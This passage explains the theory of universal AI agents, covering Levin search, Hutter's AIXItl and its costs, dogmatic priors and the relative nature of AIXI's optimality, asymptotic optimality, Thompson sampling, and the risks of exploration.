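Ghugare and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on 31 tasks. They trained neural networks that apply the same block of calculations several times before acting, which adds computation without adding parameters. Performance generally improved with more repetitions, although in the puzzle and grid tasks it often peaked at five. On tasks longer than those in training, these networks outperformed conventional ones with up to five times as many parameters.

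The theorems support Russell and Subramanian's view that the best achievable behaviour depends on the machine. They also cover a much broader class of programs than sequences of ready-made procedures. But the environment in this model waits while the policy computes, as it does for AIXI. Ghugare and colleagues also do not prove that any particular program is the best within its budget.

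## AIXItl: searching all programs within a time and length limit

A machine without a good program for its task can search for one by trying all programs. For problems whose answers are easy to check, Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that such a search takes only a constant factor longer than the fastest program for the problem, although the constant is usually enormous. AIXItl is Hutter's extension of this idea to agents. It considers programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle, and in each cycle it takes the action that one of them outputs. Choosing that program is hard because the value of an action depends on what happens later, so nobody can check it in advance.

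### Levin's universal search

To factor a large number, a search could run every program, shortest first, and check each output by multiplication. It would get stuck on the first program that never stops. A fixed limit on the computation allowed for each program prevents this. *From Grind to Grasp* gives the total computation as the number of programs times the limit, plus the computation needed for setup, and notes that each extra symbol of length roughly doubles the number of programs. But someone has to guess the limit, and the longest programs take up most of the time because there are so many of them.

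Levin's method doesn't require such a guess. It works in phases, and phase $i$ runs every program $p$ of length at most $i$ for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, so each extra bit halves the time a program gets. Because no program is the beginning of another, the fractions $2^{-\ell(p)}$ add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps.

Now suppose that a program $A$ solves the problem in $T_A$ steps. It finishes in the first phase with $2^{i-\ell(A)} \geq T_A$, which costs less than $2 \cdot 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A$ steps. The earlier phases together cost no more than that, so the whole search takes less than $4 \cdot 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A$ steps, apart from the work of testing answers and switching between programs. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the bound without the constants:

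$$T_U(x) \leq 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A(x)$$

Here $T_U(x)$ is the time the universal search takes on problem $x$. For a 20-bit solver that needs 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is about a billion. The factor $2^{\ell(A)}$ depends only on the solver's length, so it is the same for a ten-digit number as for a thousand-digit one.

One extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. Levin's measure of complexity, $Kt$, combines the two. *The program is still there* (2026) gives it as

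$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\}$$

where the minimum is over programs that print $x$, and $t(p)$ is the running time of $p$. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 30, the same as a 29-bit program that takes 2 steps. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, noted that testing candidate answers in order of increasing $Kt$, rather than length, gives the fastest possible algorithm for any search problem, up to a constant factor.

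### Shortening the search by learning

The factor $2^{\ell(A)}$ makes the basic method too slow to find solvers of any useful length. To reduce it, Achille and Soatto follow a suggestion of Solomonoff's: a system that has solved earlier problems can give short codes to the components it keeps reusing, which shortens solvers built from them. More generally, the search can draw its programs from any probability distribution $m$. The slowdown is then $1/m(A)$, up to a constant factor that depends on the solver. If training raises the probability of the right solver from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-40}$, the search becomes $2^{60}$ (about $10^{18}$) times faster.

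Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the number of bits by which the training data shorten the description of the solution. They argue that large language models can encode suitable distributions over programs, which would make the theory relevant to systems that reason in text before they answer. Such a system has to divide its time among several unfinished attempts, as Levin's search does. If it instead ran each attempt to completion before starting the next, its expected time would be infinite under any computable distribution that gives every program some probability, even if every attempt were guaranteed to finish.

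Achille and Soatto also describe a limit case in which learning becomes unnecessary. A system with unlimited time and a way to check answers can solve every solvable problem by brute force, and they call such a system a "savant". On their account, the only benefit of learning in this setting is that it saves time.

These results assume that a checker or reward function can evaluate any candidate answer. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this assumption is narrow. It fails for an agent in an unknown environment, which cannot try two actions in the same situation and compare the rewards that follow over its lifetime. An agent that searches over programs therefore needs another way to compare programs.

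### A mixture of bounded environments

Hutter first considered limiting the environments. He replaced the universal prior with a mixture of those environment programs that have at most $l$ bits and compute the probability of a percept within $t$ steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) := \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho) \leq l,\; t(\rho) \leq t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k})$$

The sum has finitely many terms, and each can be computed in finite time, so a program can compute the sum. As $t$ and $l$ grow, the mixture approaches the universal prior. Hutter thought many classification and function-minimisation tasks would fit within reasonable limits. Other environments might not, such as the chemistry of biomolecules or a game against an opponent who is hard to simulate.

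An agent with this prior still has to plan. If it looks $h$ cycles ahead with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible percepts, choosing an action takes time proportional to

$$|\mathcal{A}|^h\,|\mathcal{E}|^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

An agent that knows its environment and plans by evaluating every possible future needs at least $|\mathcal{A}|^h\,|\mathcal{E}|^h \cdot t$ steps. The agent that has to learn its environment is therefore slower by a factor of $2^l$, as in Levin's bound.

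However, the result compares the agent only with very weak planners, those that search every possible future. As in AIXI's own search, the number of futures grows exponentially with the horizon, and a practical planner skips nearly all of them. Hutter gives chess as an example. Given $2^l$ times as much time, the mixture agent would outperform any program that searches every line of play within $t$ steps, but a program that searches this way in a reasonable time plays badly. Hutter concluded that the agent would be practically useless even without the factor of $2^l$.

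The same approach works better for prediction, where there is no tree of futures to search. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a bounded predictor that is competitive with every short, fast predictor, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the predictor it is compared with. Hutter's mixture covers binary predictors of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t/2$ steps, but only if they recompute each prediction from scratch. He considered this restriction a serious defect because almost any useful system stores intermediate results from one cycle to the next.

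In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) makes a mixture computable without limiting the length of its programs. He replaces Turing machines with languages in which every program stops, and uses arithmetic that can compute an infinite sum to as many digits as the agent needs. Small random changes to the prior weights make exact ties between actions infinitely unlikely, so the comparison of actions also stops. Katayama describes AIXItl, by contrast, as limiting the length and running time of environment programs, but that description fits Hutter's mixture better than the algorithm Hutter finally chose. Katayama's agent keeps AIXI's full alternation of sums and maxima, so it has the same planning problem as Hutter's mixture.

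### Programs with a claimed value

For AIXItl, Hutter limited the time and length of the agent's programs instead of the environment's. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) first set out the construction, and Hutter's 2003 account is nearly the same. The limits apply to complete agents, which may plan by any method and store results between cycles.

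Each candidate program $p$ receives the history $h$, including the actions that AIXItl actually took. It outputs an action and a number $w_p(h)$, the claimed value, which estimates how much reward $p$ would collect from then on. The ideal number would be the program's true value under the universal prior:

$$V_\xi^p(h) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,R(p, q, h)$$

Here $R(p,q,h)$ is the total reward that $p$ would still receive from environment program $q$ after history $h$. No program can compute this value exactly, so AIXItl must use estimates. If it accepted them without checking, a useless program could win every comparison by outputting a huge estimate.

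Hutter's solution is to allow underestimates but not overestimates. A program is a valid approximation, written $VA(p)$, if its claimed value never exceeds its true value:

$$VA(p) \iff w_p(h) \leq V_\xi^p(h) \text{ for every history } h$$

A program can compute an underestimate of its value because Hutter requires rewards to be non-negative and, as in AIXI's one-line equation, does not divide the weights to turn them into probabilities. Each environment the program simulates can then only increase the sum or leave it unchanged. In the earlier example with environment programs of 3, 5 and 5 bits, a program that outputs R with one cycle left and has simulated only one of the 5-bit environments can safely claim $1/32$, although its true value is $2/32$. If rewards could be negative, an environment it had not yet simulated might cancel the gain.

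Hutter also argues that good valid approximations exist, given enough time. A program can approximate AIXI's optimal value from below for $i$ steps, then output the best action and value found so far. As $i$ grows, the claimed value approaches the optimal value for every history. The speed of convergence may differ between cycles, but AIXItl can switch programs from cycle to cycle.

### The algorithm

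AIXItl has a third limit, $l_P$, on the length of proofs. It also needs a formal logical system that can express statements about programs. A proof in this system is a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by fixed rules, so a program can check it.

Before the first cycle, AIXItl prepares its list of programs:

1. It goes through all binary strings of length $l_P$ and checks whether each one encodes a proof of $VA(p)$ for some program $p$. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
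2. It discards every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. It adds a timer to each remaining program. If the program produces no output within $t$ steps in some cycle, AIXItl stops it and sets its claimed value for that cycle to 0.

In each cycle, AIXItl then does the following:

4. It gives the latest action and percept to every program on the list, and each program continues from where it stopped in the previous cycle.
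5. It finds the program with the highest claimed value and takes that program's action.
6. It receives the next percept from the environment and returns to step 4.

Running all programs of limited length is an old idea. Hutter compares it to typing monkeys, one of whom eventually writes Shakespeare. He regards the rule for selecting the best program as the new part.

A program can make the required proof simpler by including a check that sets its claimed value to 0 whenever the program cannot guarantee a higher one. The proof of $VA(p)$ then only has to show that the check works, which is usually easy.

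### Three programs and their claims

Suppose that the list of candidates contains only three programs, with these outputs in the first cycle.

| Program | Action | Claimed value | True value | Proof of validity found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0.40 | 0.45 | yes |
| B | right | 0.25 | 0.70 | yes |
| C | wait | 0.90 | 0.10 | no |

C has the highest claim, but it is not a valid approximation. If the formal system proves only true statements, it cannot prove $VA(C)$, so C never gets onto the list. A's claim is higher than B's, so AIXItl goes left. B would have collected more reward, but AIXItl has no access to the true values in the fourth column.

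A programmer could add code to B that simulates more environments and raises B's claim to, say, 0.60. AIXItl would then go right, as long as the new version still fitted within $l$ bits and $t$ steps and had a proof of validity of length $l_P$. Every program therefore has to divide its time between choosing a good action and establishing how good that action is.

### The optimality theorem

Hutter states the optimality of AIXItl in terms of an order relation on programs. He calls $p$ "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p'$ if its claimed value is at least as high after every possible history:

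$$p \succeq^c p' \iff w_p(h) \geq w_{p'}(h) \text{ for every history } h$$

The relation is a partial order. If each of two programs has the higher claimed value after some histories, neither ranks above the other.

By the theorem, AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than any program $p$ of at most $l$ bits that runs within $t$ steps per cycle and has a proof of $VA(p)$ of length at most $l_P$. This is because all these programs are on AIXItl's list, and in each cycle AIXItl follows the program with the highest claim.

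Hutter also gives the resources that AIXItl needs, up to constant factors:

| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$ |
| Setup time | $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ |
| Time per cycle | $2^l \cdot t$ |

AIXItl's own program is short because it contains only a fixed search procedure and the three limits. For $l = 100$, $t = 10^9$ and $l_P = 1{,}000$, the limits take about 47 bits. The setup time comes from checking $2^{l_P}$ strings, each of which takes time proportional to $l_P^2$. The time per cycle comes from running up to $2^l$ programs for up to $t$ steps each.

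### What one cycle costs

A limit of 100 bits is very tight, since it allows about twelve characters of ordinary text. Suppose that each program may run for $10^9$ steps per cycle, and that the computer executes $10^{18}$ steps per second. There are about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ programs to run, so one cycle takes

$$\frac{2^{100} \times 10^9 \text{ steps}}{10^{18} \text{ steps per second}} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{21} \text{ seconds} \approx 4 \times 10^{13} \text{ years}$$

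That is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The calculation assumes that every program passes the proof search. If only one in a billion passed, a cycle would still take 40,000 years.

Faster hardware helps very little, because each doubling of speed lets AIXItl search programs only one bit longer. With the same computer and the same limit of $10^9$ steps, it could search programs of up to about 30 bits if it had to act once a second, and about 46 bits if it acted once a day.

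The setup takes even longer, because a proof of $VA(p)$ has to mention $p$ and is normally much longer than $p$. Even for $l_P = 1{,}000$, which is optimistic, the formula gives about $10^{307}$ steps, or more than $10^{281}$ years. Hutter acknowledges that this one-time setup takes much more computation than all the cycles that follow in any realistic lifetime. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber estimates that the constant slowdowns in such methods are typically far greater than $10^{1000}$.

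### Whether AIXItl beats every agent with the same bounds

In 2003, Hutter summarised the theorem by calling AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent limited to time $t$ and length $l$. His 2002 paper, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, had called it "superior" to any other such agent, without the qualifier "effectively". The theorem supports a much weaker claim, and Hutter lists most of the reasons himself.

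AIXItl runs only programs that have a proof of validity no longer than $l_P$. It can therefore miss a fast and capable program that is a valid approximation, because the program's shortest proof is too long or because the formal system contains no proof of its validity. Raising $l_P$ by one bit admits some of these programs but doubles the setup time.

The order relation also compares claimed values, not the rewards agents collect. A program that plays excellent chess but always claims 0 ranks below one that plays badly and justifies a claim of 0.01. Hutter doubted that programs above a certain complexity could find good actions without some process of justification, but he accepted that this justification might not translate into a lower bound on value under the universal prior in a reasonable time. For example, a chess program may evaluate a position by how often similar positions led to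 a win. Its claim has to bound the sum of rewards over all environment programs that fit the history, and the win frequency gives little information about that sum.

AIXItl may also collect less than the claim it acts on. A valid claim is a lower bound on what a program would collect if it stayed in control for the rest of the lifetime, but AIXItl may replace the program after one cycle. In the example above, A validly claims 0.40, and its true value of 0.45 depends on its later actions. Suppose that the first percept brings no reward and is what every environment predicted. A's true value is still 0.45, but its claim may fall to 0.10 in the second cycle. If a fourth program D, which claimed less than A in the first cycle, now has a claimed and true value of 0.15, AIXItl switches to D. If it stays with D, it collects 0.15 in expectation, less than the 0.40 that A claimed in the first cycle.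 The theorem still holds, since AIXItl had the highest claim on the list in both cycles.

Switching causes a further problem when programs have different strategies, because each program must be able to continue from situations that others created. Hutter again used the example of chess, where it is difficult to take over another player's game halfway through. A specialist program may steer the environment into a position that only it can handle, and then lose control to a program with a higher claim. Hutter expected little trouble if the environment consists of independent episodes, because a better program can take over between games. He thought the same might hold for environments whose parts are only loosely connected, but left the question open for other environments.

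Finally, AIXItl needs up to about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle, while the agents it is compared with are limited to $t$. In the 100-bit example, it uses about $10^{39}$ steps to outrank agents limited to a billion.

### Why AIXItl is not bounded-optimal

Hutter considered a stronger goal, an agent that runs within $t$ steps and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that does so. He warned that no such agent may exist, because his ordering requires one agent to do at least as well as all the others after every history, and different programs may be best in different situations. Russell and Subramanian avoid this difficulty by comparing programs on a single overall score, so a best program always exists.

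The theorem does not show that AIXItl is that program. If the machine above acts once a second, it has $10^{18}$ steps per cycle. With $t = 10^9$, AIXItl can run programs of up to 30 bits. Another program on the same machine could spend all $10^{18}$ steps on a single computation and use as much code as the memory holds. AIXItl's search excludes such a program because it exceeds the length limit and would exceed the time limit by a factor of a billion. Changing the limits does not help, because each doubling of $t$ reduces $l$ by one bit.

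The claim does not hold under asymptotic bounded optimality either, which lets the program run on a machine faster by a constant factor. The factor $2^l$ is constant for fixed $l$, but the program on the faster machine must still do as well as every rival on the original machine, including rivals longer than $l$ bits.

Under bounded optimality, the designer searches for a program before the agent starts, whereas AIXItl does the searching itself. It checks proofs beforehand, but it keeps all the programs that pass and runs them again in every cycle. It therefore doesn't need a designer who knows the environment, but it uses nearly all of its time on programs whose output it ignores.

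### Hutter's replies

Hutter called the factor $2^l$ in the running time "unreasonably large" and thought a direct implementation would be possible, at best, in toy environments. He expected it to be very difficult to remove the factor without giving up universality. As a start, he suggested replacing the blind enumeration of programs and proofs with more selective methods, such as genetic algorithms and advanced theorem provers.

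Hutter's main reply was that if some program of length $l$ and time $t$ outperforms humans, AIXItl will too, apart from a very large constant factor in time. He conceded that this might only move the problem of artificial intelligence to a different level. But he considered it real progress to have reduced the problem to questions of computation, because other general systems made stronger assumptions about the environment or lacked a clear claim to universal optimality. Like the theorem, however, his conclusion about outperforming humans requires that the program can justify its actions with high claims, has a short enough proof of validity, and can cope with interruptions by other programs.

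Hutter used encrypted messages to illustrate the separation of learning from computation. A common form of encryption uses the product of two large prime numbers as its public key, and anyone who can factor the key can read the message. The rule for decryption is short, so AIXI would need very little information to learn it. Applying the rule without knowing the factors takes an extremely long time, but AIXI's definition doesn't take computation time into account. AIXItl could in theory find the factors once, during a long enough setup, and decrypt quickly afterwards, though Hutter added that no practical setup time would be enough.

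He also saw an advantage of proofs over simulation. Some short programs, such as some that compute the digits of $\pi$, are very slow but have longer, faster equivalents. The short versions carry most of the weight in the universal prior. A program that can prove the two versions equivalent can count the short version's weight in its claimed value without running the short version.

Hutter pointed to his 2002 algorithm as a theoretical solution to the factor $2^l$. The algorithm takes a program that defines a function and searches for proofs that other programs compute the same function within a stated time. While searching, it runs the proven program with the lowest time bound for the current input. According to *The program is still there*, the algorithm's running time is at most five times the provable time bound of any such program, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to compute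 that bound, plus a further constant that does not depend on the input.

AIXItl is a computable function from histories to actions, so this algorithm could in principle run it. If a much faster program provably chose the same actions, the factor $2^l$ would disappear from the time per cycle. The time needed to find the proof would remain as an additive constant, which may again be enormous. If no faster equivalent exists, or none can be proved equivalent, the algorithm would not speed up AIXItl.

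Schmidhuber objects that the proof searchers in both of Hutter's algorithms are fixed. They can find faster programs for a task but cannot speed up their own search, so the huge constants never shrink. He proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher, once it proves that the change is useful.

### Whether AIXItl approaches AIXI

If AIXItl is a step towards AIXI, its behaviour should come closer to AIXI's as the three limits grow. In 2003, Hutter expected this "in some sense" but did not prove it. Leike and Hutter later found that ties between actions can prevent convergence, which is a reason to look at values instead of individual actions.

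*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* cites a convergence result for AIXItl from a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. The result relies on value being lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below. With discounted rewards, this holds if all rewards are non-negative and zero is among them, but it can fail if some are negative. Convergence also depends on the strength of the formal system, because AIXItl can use a better approximation only if the system can prove it valid.

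Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and this dependence on a formal system an additional point of failure. He constructed a universal prior aimed specifically at the agent's reliance on proofs. The proof search's performance can therefore depend on the reference machine, which also determines the weights of environments in AIXI.

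## How far the choice of prior decides what is optimal

AIXI's first choice in the example with three environment programs depended on the programs' lengths, which depend on the reference machine. On another universal machine, the program that rewards L might take 6 bits and the two that reward R might take 3 and 5 bits. The weights are then 1/64, 8/64 and 2/64, which sum to 11/64. With one cycle to go, L is worth 1/11 and R is worth 10/11, so AIXI's first choice changes from L to R, although the three environments behave as before.

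A wrong first choice does little harm here. If L is the rewarded action, one unrewarded R eliminates both programs that favoured R, and the agent switches. The choice of machine also has a limited effect on prediction with Solomonoff's prior. If one machine needs 7 more bits than another to describe a sequence, the bound on the predictor's total squared error rises by only about 2.4.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable protection against a bad reference machine, because its prior also affects which actions it tries and so what it can learn.

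### Dogmatic priors

Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing, and any universal mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that produces the same percepts as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". They then form a new mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

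The new mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal. Leike and Hutter call its prior a dogmatic prior.

Suppose AIXI uses this prior and has followed $\pi$ so far. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ have assigned the same probability to the percepts so far, their weights are still in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. A deviation therefore leads to hell with probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Leike and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1, so a deviation is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth at least as much as under $\xi$. Whenever the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is therefore the only optimal one.

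With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI does nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than 0.01, even if another action would bring the maximum reward forever. It never finds this out, because it could refute $\nu$ only by trying another action.

The same construction can make AIXI fail at simple tasks. If the task is to predict bits and $\pi$ gets every third bit right, AIXI also gets a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. If the task is to choose among slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead avoids this failure in the prediction task, because future punishments don't affect its choices.

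The proof relies on the mixture $\xi$ belonging to Hutter's class of environments. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike extends the result to classes that do not contain their own mixture. He pairs each environment with a version that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and he gives this version much more weight than the original.

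Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles and two actions. Every program on the prior's reference machine begins with an $m$-bit key. In each cycle, one bit of the key determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it. All keys have equal weight, so the agent's choice doesn't affect the percepts it expects, and every policy is optimal.

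### Pareto optimality and the Legg-Hutter measure

Hutter also showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not depend on the weights that the prior gives to the environments. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments.

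To see why, suppose a rival policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good as $\pi$ everywhere. The argument works even if no program computes $\pi$, because the environment only needs to store one finite history and one action.

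The consequences for the Legg-Hutter measure are more serious. AIXI gets the highest score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure, but Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They do this by choosing a computable policy with a very low score and giving AIXI a dogmatic prior for that policy.

The measure can also change while the agent stays the same. Let $a$ be AIXI's first action on its own reference machine, and consider an environment in which $a$ leads to zero reward forever and every other first action earns the maximum reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight in the measure, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which its score is within $\varepsilon$ of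 the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes a policy that does nothing.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the reference machine. Two of its guarantees remain. AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own policy, although not the value of actions it avoids. Its value also converges to the optimum if its horizon grows without limit and its prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always return to any state.

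### Asymptotic optimality

An agent's value might still converge to the best possible value in every environment, whatever its prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this convergence. Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to 0. Under weak asymptotic optimality, the average gap over the agent's lifetime so far goes to 0, so the agent may make serious mistakes forever if the share of its time they take up also goes to 0.

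Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 for AIXI and every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the proof shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a prior that is not contrived. Action 0 always yields a reward of 1/2. Action 1 yields a reward of 0 before some unknown cycle $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never yielding a reward, and spreads the rest over all starting cycles, with later ones less likely. Its discount factor is 0.9.

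At the start, trying action 1 is worthwhile. It pays immediately with probability 1/4, and the plan of trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries action 1 in cycle 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it never pays is now 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay in cycle 200, the agent collects half the available reward forever.

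More exploration does not always solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives none. To converge to the optimum, the agent has to stop taking the unrewarded action many times in a row. But in another computable environment, such a run would lead to a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and the agent would never discover it.

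This argument need not hold for policies that randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including probabilistic ones, as long as its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

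### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a simpler way to add exploration to a Bayesian agent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends it as a remedy for bad priors. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a version that repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
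2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is long enough to include nearly all of the discounted reward.

AIXI averages over all environments, so a heavily weighted environment that punishes deviation can determine every decision. A Thompson sampler acts on one hypothesis at a time. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred comes from $\xi$ instead of $\nu$, and the optimal policy for that draw may deviate from $\pi$. Once the agent deviates and receives any reward, it can permanently rule out $\nu$.

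Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value goes to 0 in every environment of a countable class. The true environment's weight never falls to 0, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what the optimal policy yields. If another environment wrongly implies that a different policy is better, the agent eventually draws that environment and tests the policy.

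The guarantee, called asymptotic optimality in mean, is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality because the agent may keep making mistakes as long as their probability goes to 0. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent infinitely often leaves a steady reward to check whether a locked path has opened. They left open whether the agent is also weakly asymptotically optimal, although Cohen and his co-authors later described it that way.

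Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward in the short run. In a variant of another example by Leike and colleagues, one slot machine always gives a reward of 0.99. One of 1,000 others gives 1, the rest give nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A Bayesian agent that plans about 20 cycles ahead chooses the safe machine. A Thompson sampler never does, because that machine is not the best choice in any environment it might draw. It tries about 500 machines on average, which loses it about 495 units of reward relative to the Bayesian agent. It then earns 0.01 more per cycle than the Bayesian agent, so it needs about 49,500 more cycles to catch up.

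### Exploration and irreversible harm

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. If the agent has fallen into a trap it cannot escape, every action is equally bad, so the agent counts as optimal. Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average regret per cycle goes to 0, but their proof requires a well-behaved discount function and an environment where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

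In 2020, Cohen and colleagues studied asymptotically optimal agents in environments without this safety, assuming that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. They proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent therefore either is destroyed or loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose all such opportunities only by losing much of its ability to act.

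The proof starts from the fact that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. After the agent has tried a risky course of action ten times, some computable environment matches everything it has observed but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. An agent that never made the eleventh attempt would be far from optimal in that environment, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every further attempt, so the agent has to repeat the action infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and this approaches 0 as the attempts continue.

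For weak asymptotic optimality, the slightly weaker conclusion is that either the event happens or opportunities for it stop arising regularly. The theorems give no timescale, so an agent might operate for a long time before trying anything fatal. But they apply to Thompson sampling, Inq and the other asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues reviewed.

Cohen and colleagues therefore think it can be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. Whether it stops at a sensible point depends on its prior. A contributor to the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* argued that we can say little about how much a Bayesian agent will explore, because almost every policy is optimal under some universal prior.

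They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. When Mentee expects to learn enough from the result, it asks the mentor to act. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to 0. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since the mentor may never try the best course of action. Deferring protects the agent only if the mentor avoids dangerous actions.

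### Bennett's interpreter argument

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) draws a broader conclusion from Leike and Hutter's results. He represents an AI system as software $f_1$, an interpreter $f_2$ that runs it, and a world $f_3$ in which it succeeds or fails, so performance is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. Bennett argues that any claim about the intelligence of $f_1$ alone is subjective, because the same software can behave differently under another interpreter. He calls the idea of an intelligent program that exists apart from its hardware "computational dualism", comparing it to Descartes' division between mind and body.

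The argument is sound for ordinary software, since a string of bits has no behaviour until some machine runs it. But AIXI's reference machine determines how much weight each environment gets, and it need not be the hardware that runs the agent. Two computers that implemented the same policy would behave identically, whatever reference machine the policy's designer had used. Leike and Hutter's theorems are about the agent's beliefs, so they support Bennett's point about hardware only by analogy.

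Bennett's alternative treats the agent as part of its environment and describes tasks by their inputs and correct outputs. He recommends the "weakest" policy that fits the examples seen so far, meaning the one compatible with the most possible outputs. He proves that this policy is the most likely to generalise to new tasks, and derives an upper bound on intelligence that he calls objective.

The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends the assumption by arguing that any other distribution would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But a uniform distribution is still a prior. The set of tasks also depends on a vocabulary, which is the set of statements the physical system can express. Bennett lets the vocabulary vary when he derives the upper bound, but he still needs the uniform distribution, so his bound is objective only for someone who accepts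 that distribution.

### Can a better machine or more data fix the prior?

One reply to Leike and Hutter is that their reference machines are contrived. They agree, and suggest that their results could guide a search for more natural machines. An obvious requirement is that a natural machine and a standard one can simulate each other with short programs.

Leike and Hutter calculated the overhead of such simulations for their own examples. The dogmatic machine can simulate the standard one with at most $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 20 bits for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. For the standard machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the overhead is roughly the length of a description of the policy $\pi$, $\varepsilon$ and the standard machine, and a policy such as doing nothing has a very short description. A limit on overhead would therefore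 not exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies, though it would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because that prior's programs need one extra bit per cycle. A constant overhead that adds a few errors to a predictor's lifetime total can make an agent lose nearly all its reward in every cycle.

The requirement also assumes that someone has chosen the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by ranking machines according to how easily other machines simulate them. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists.

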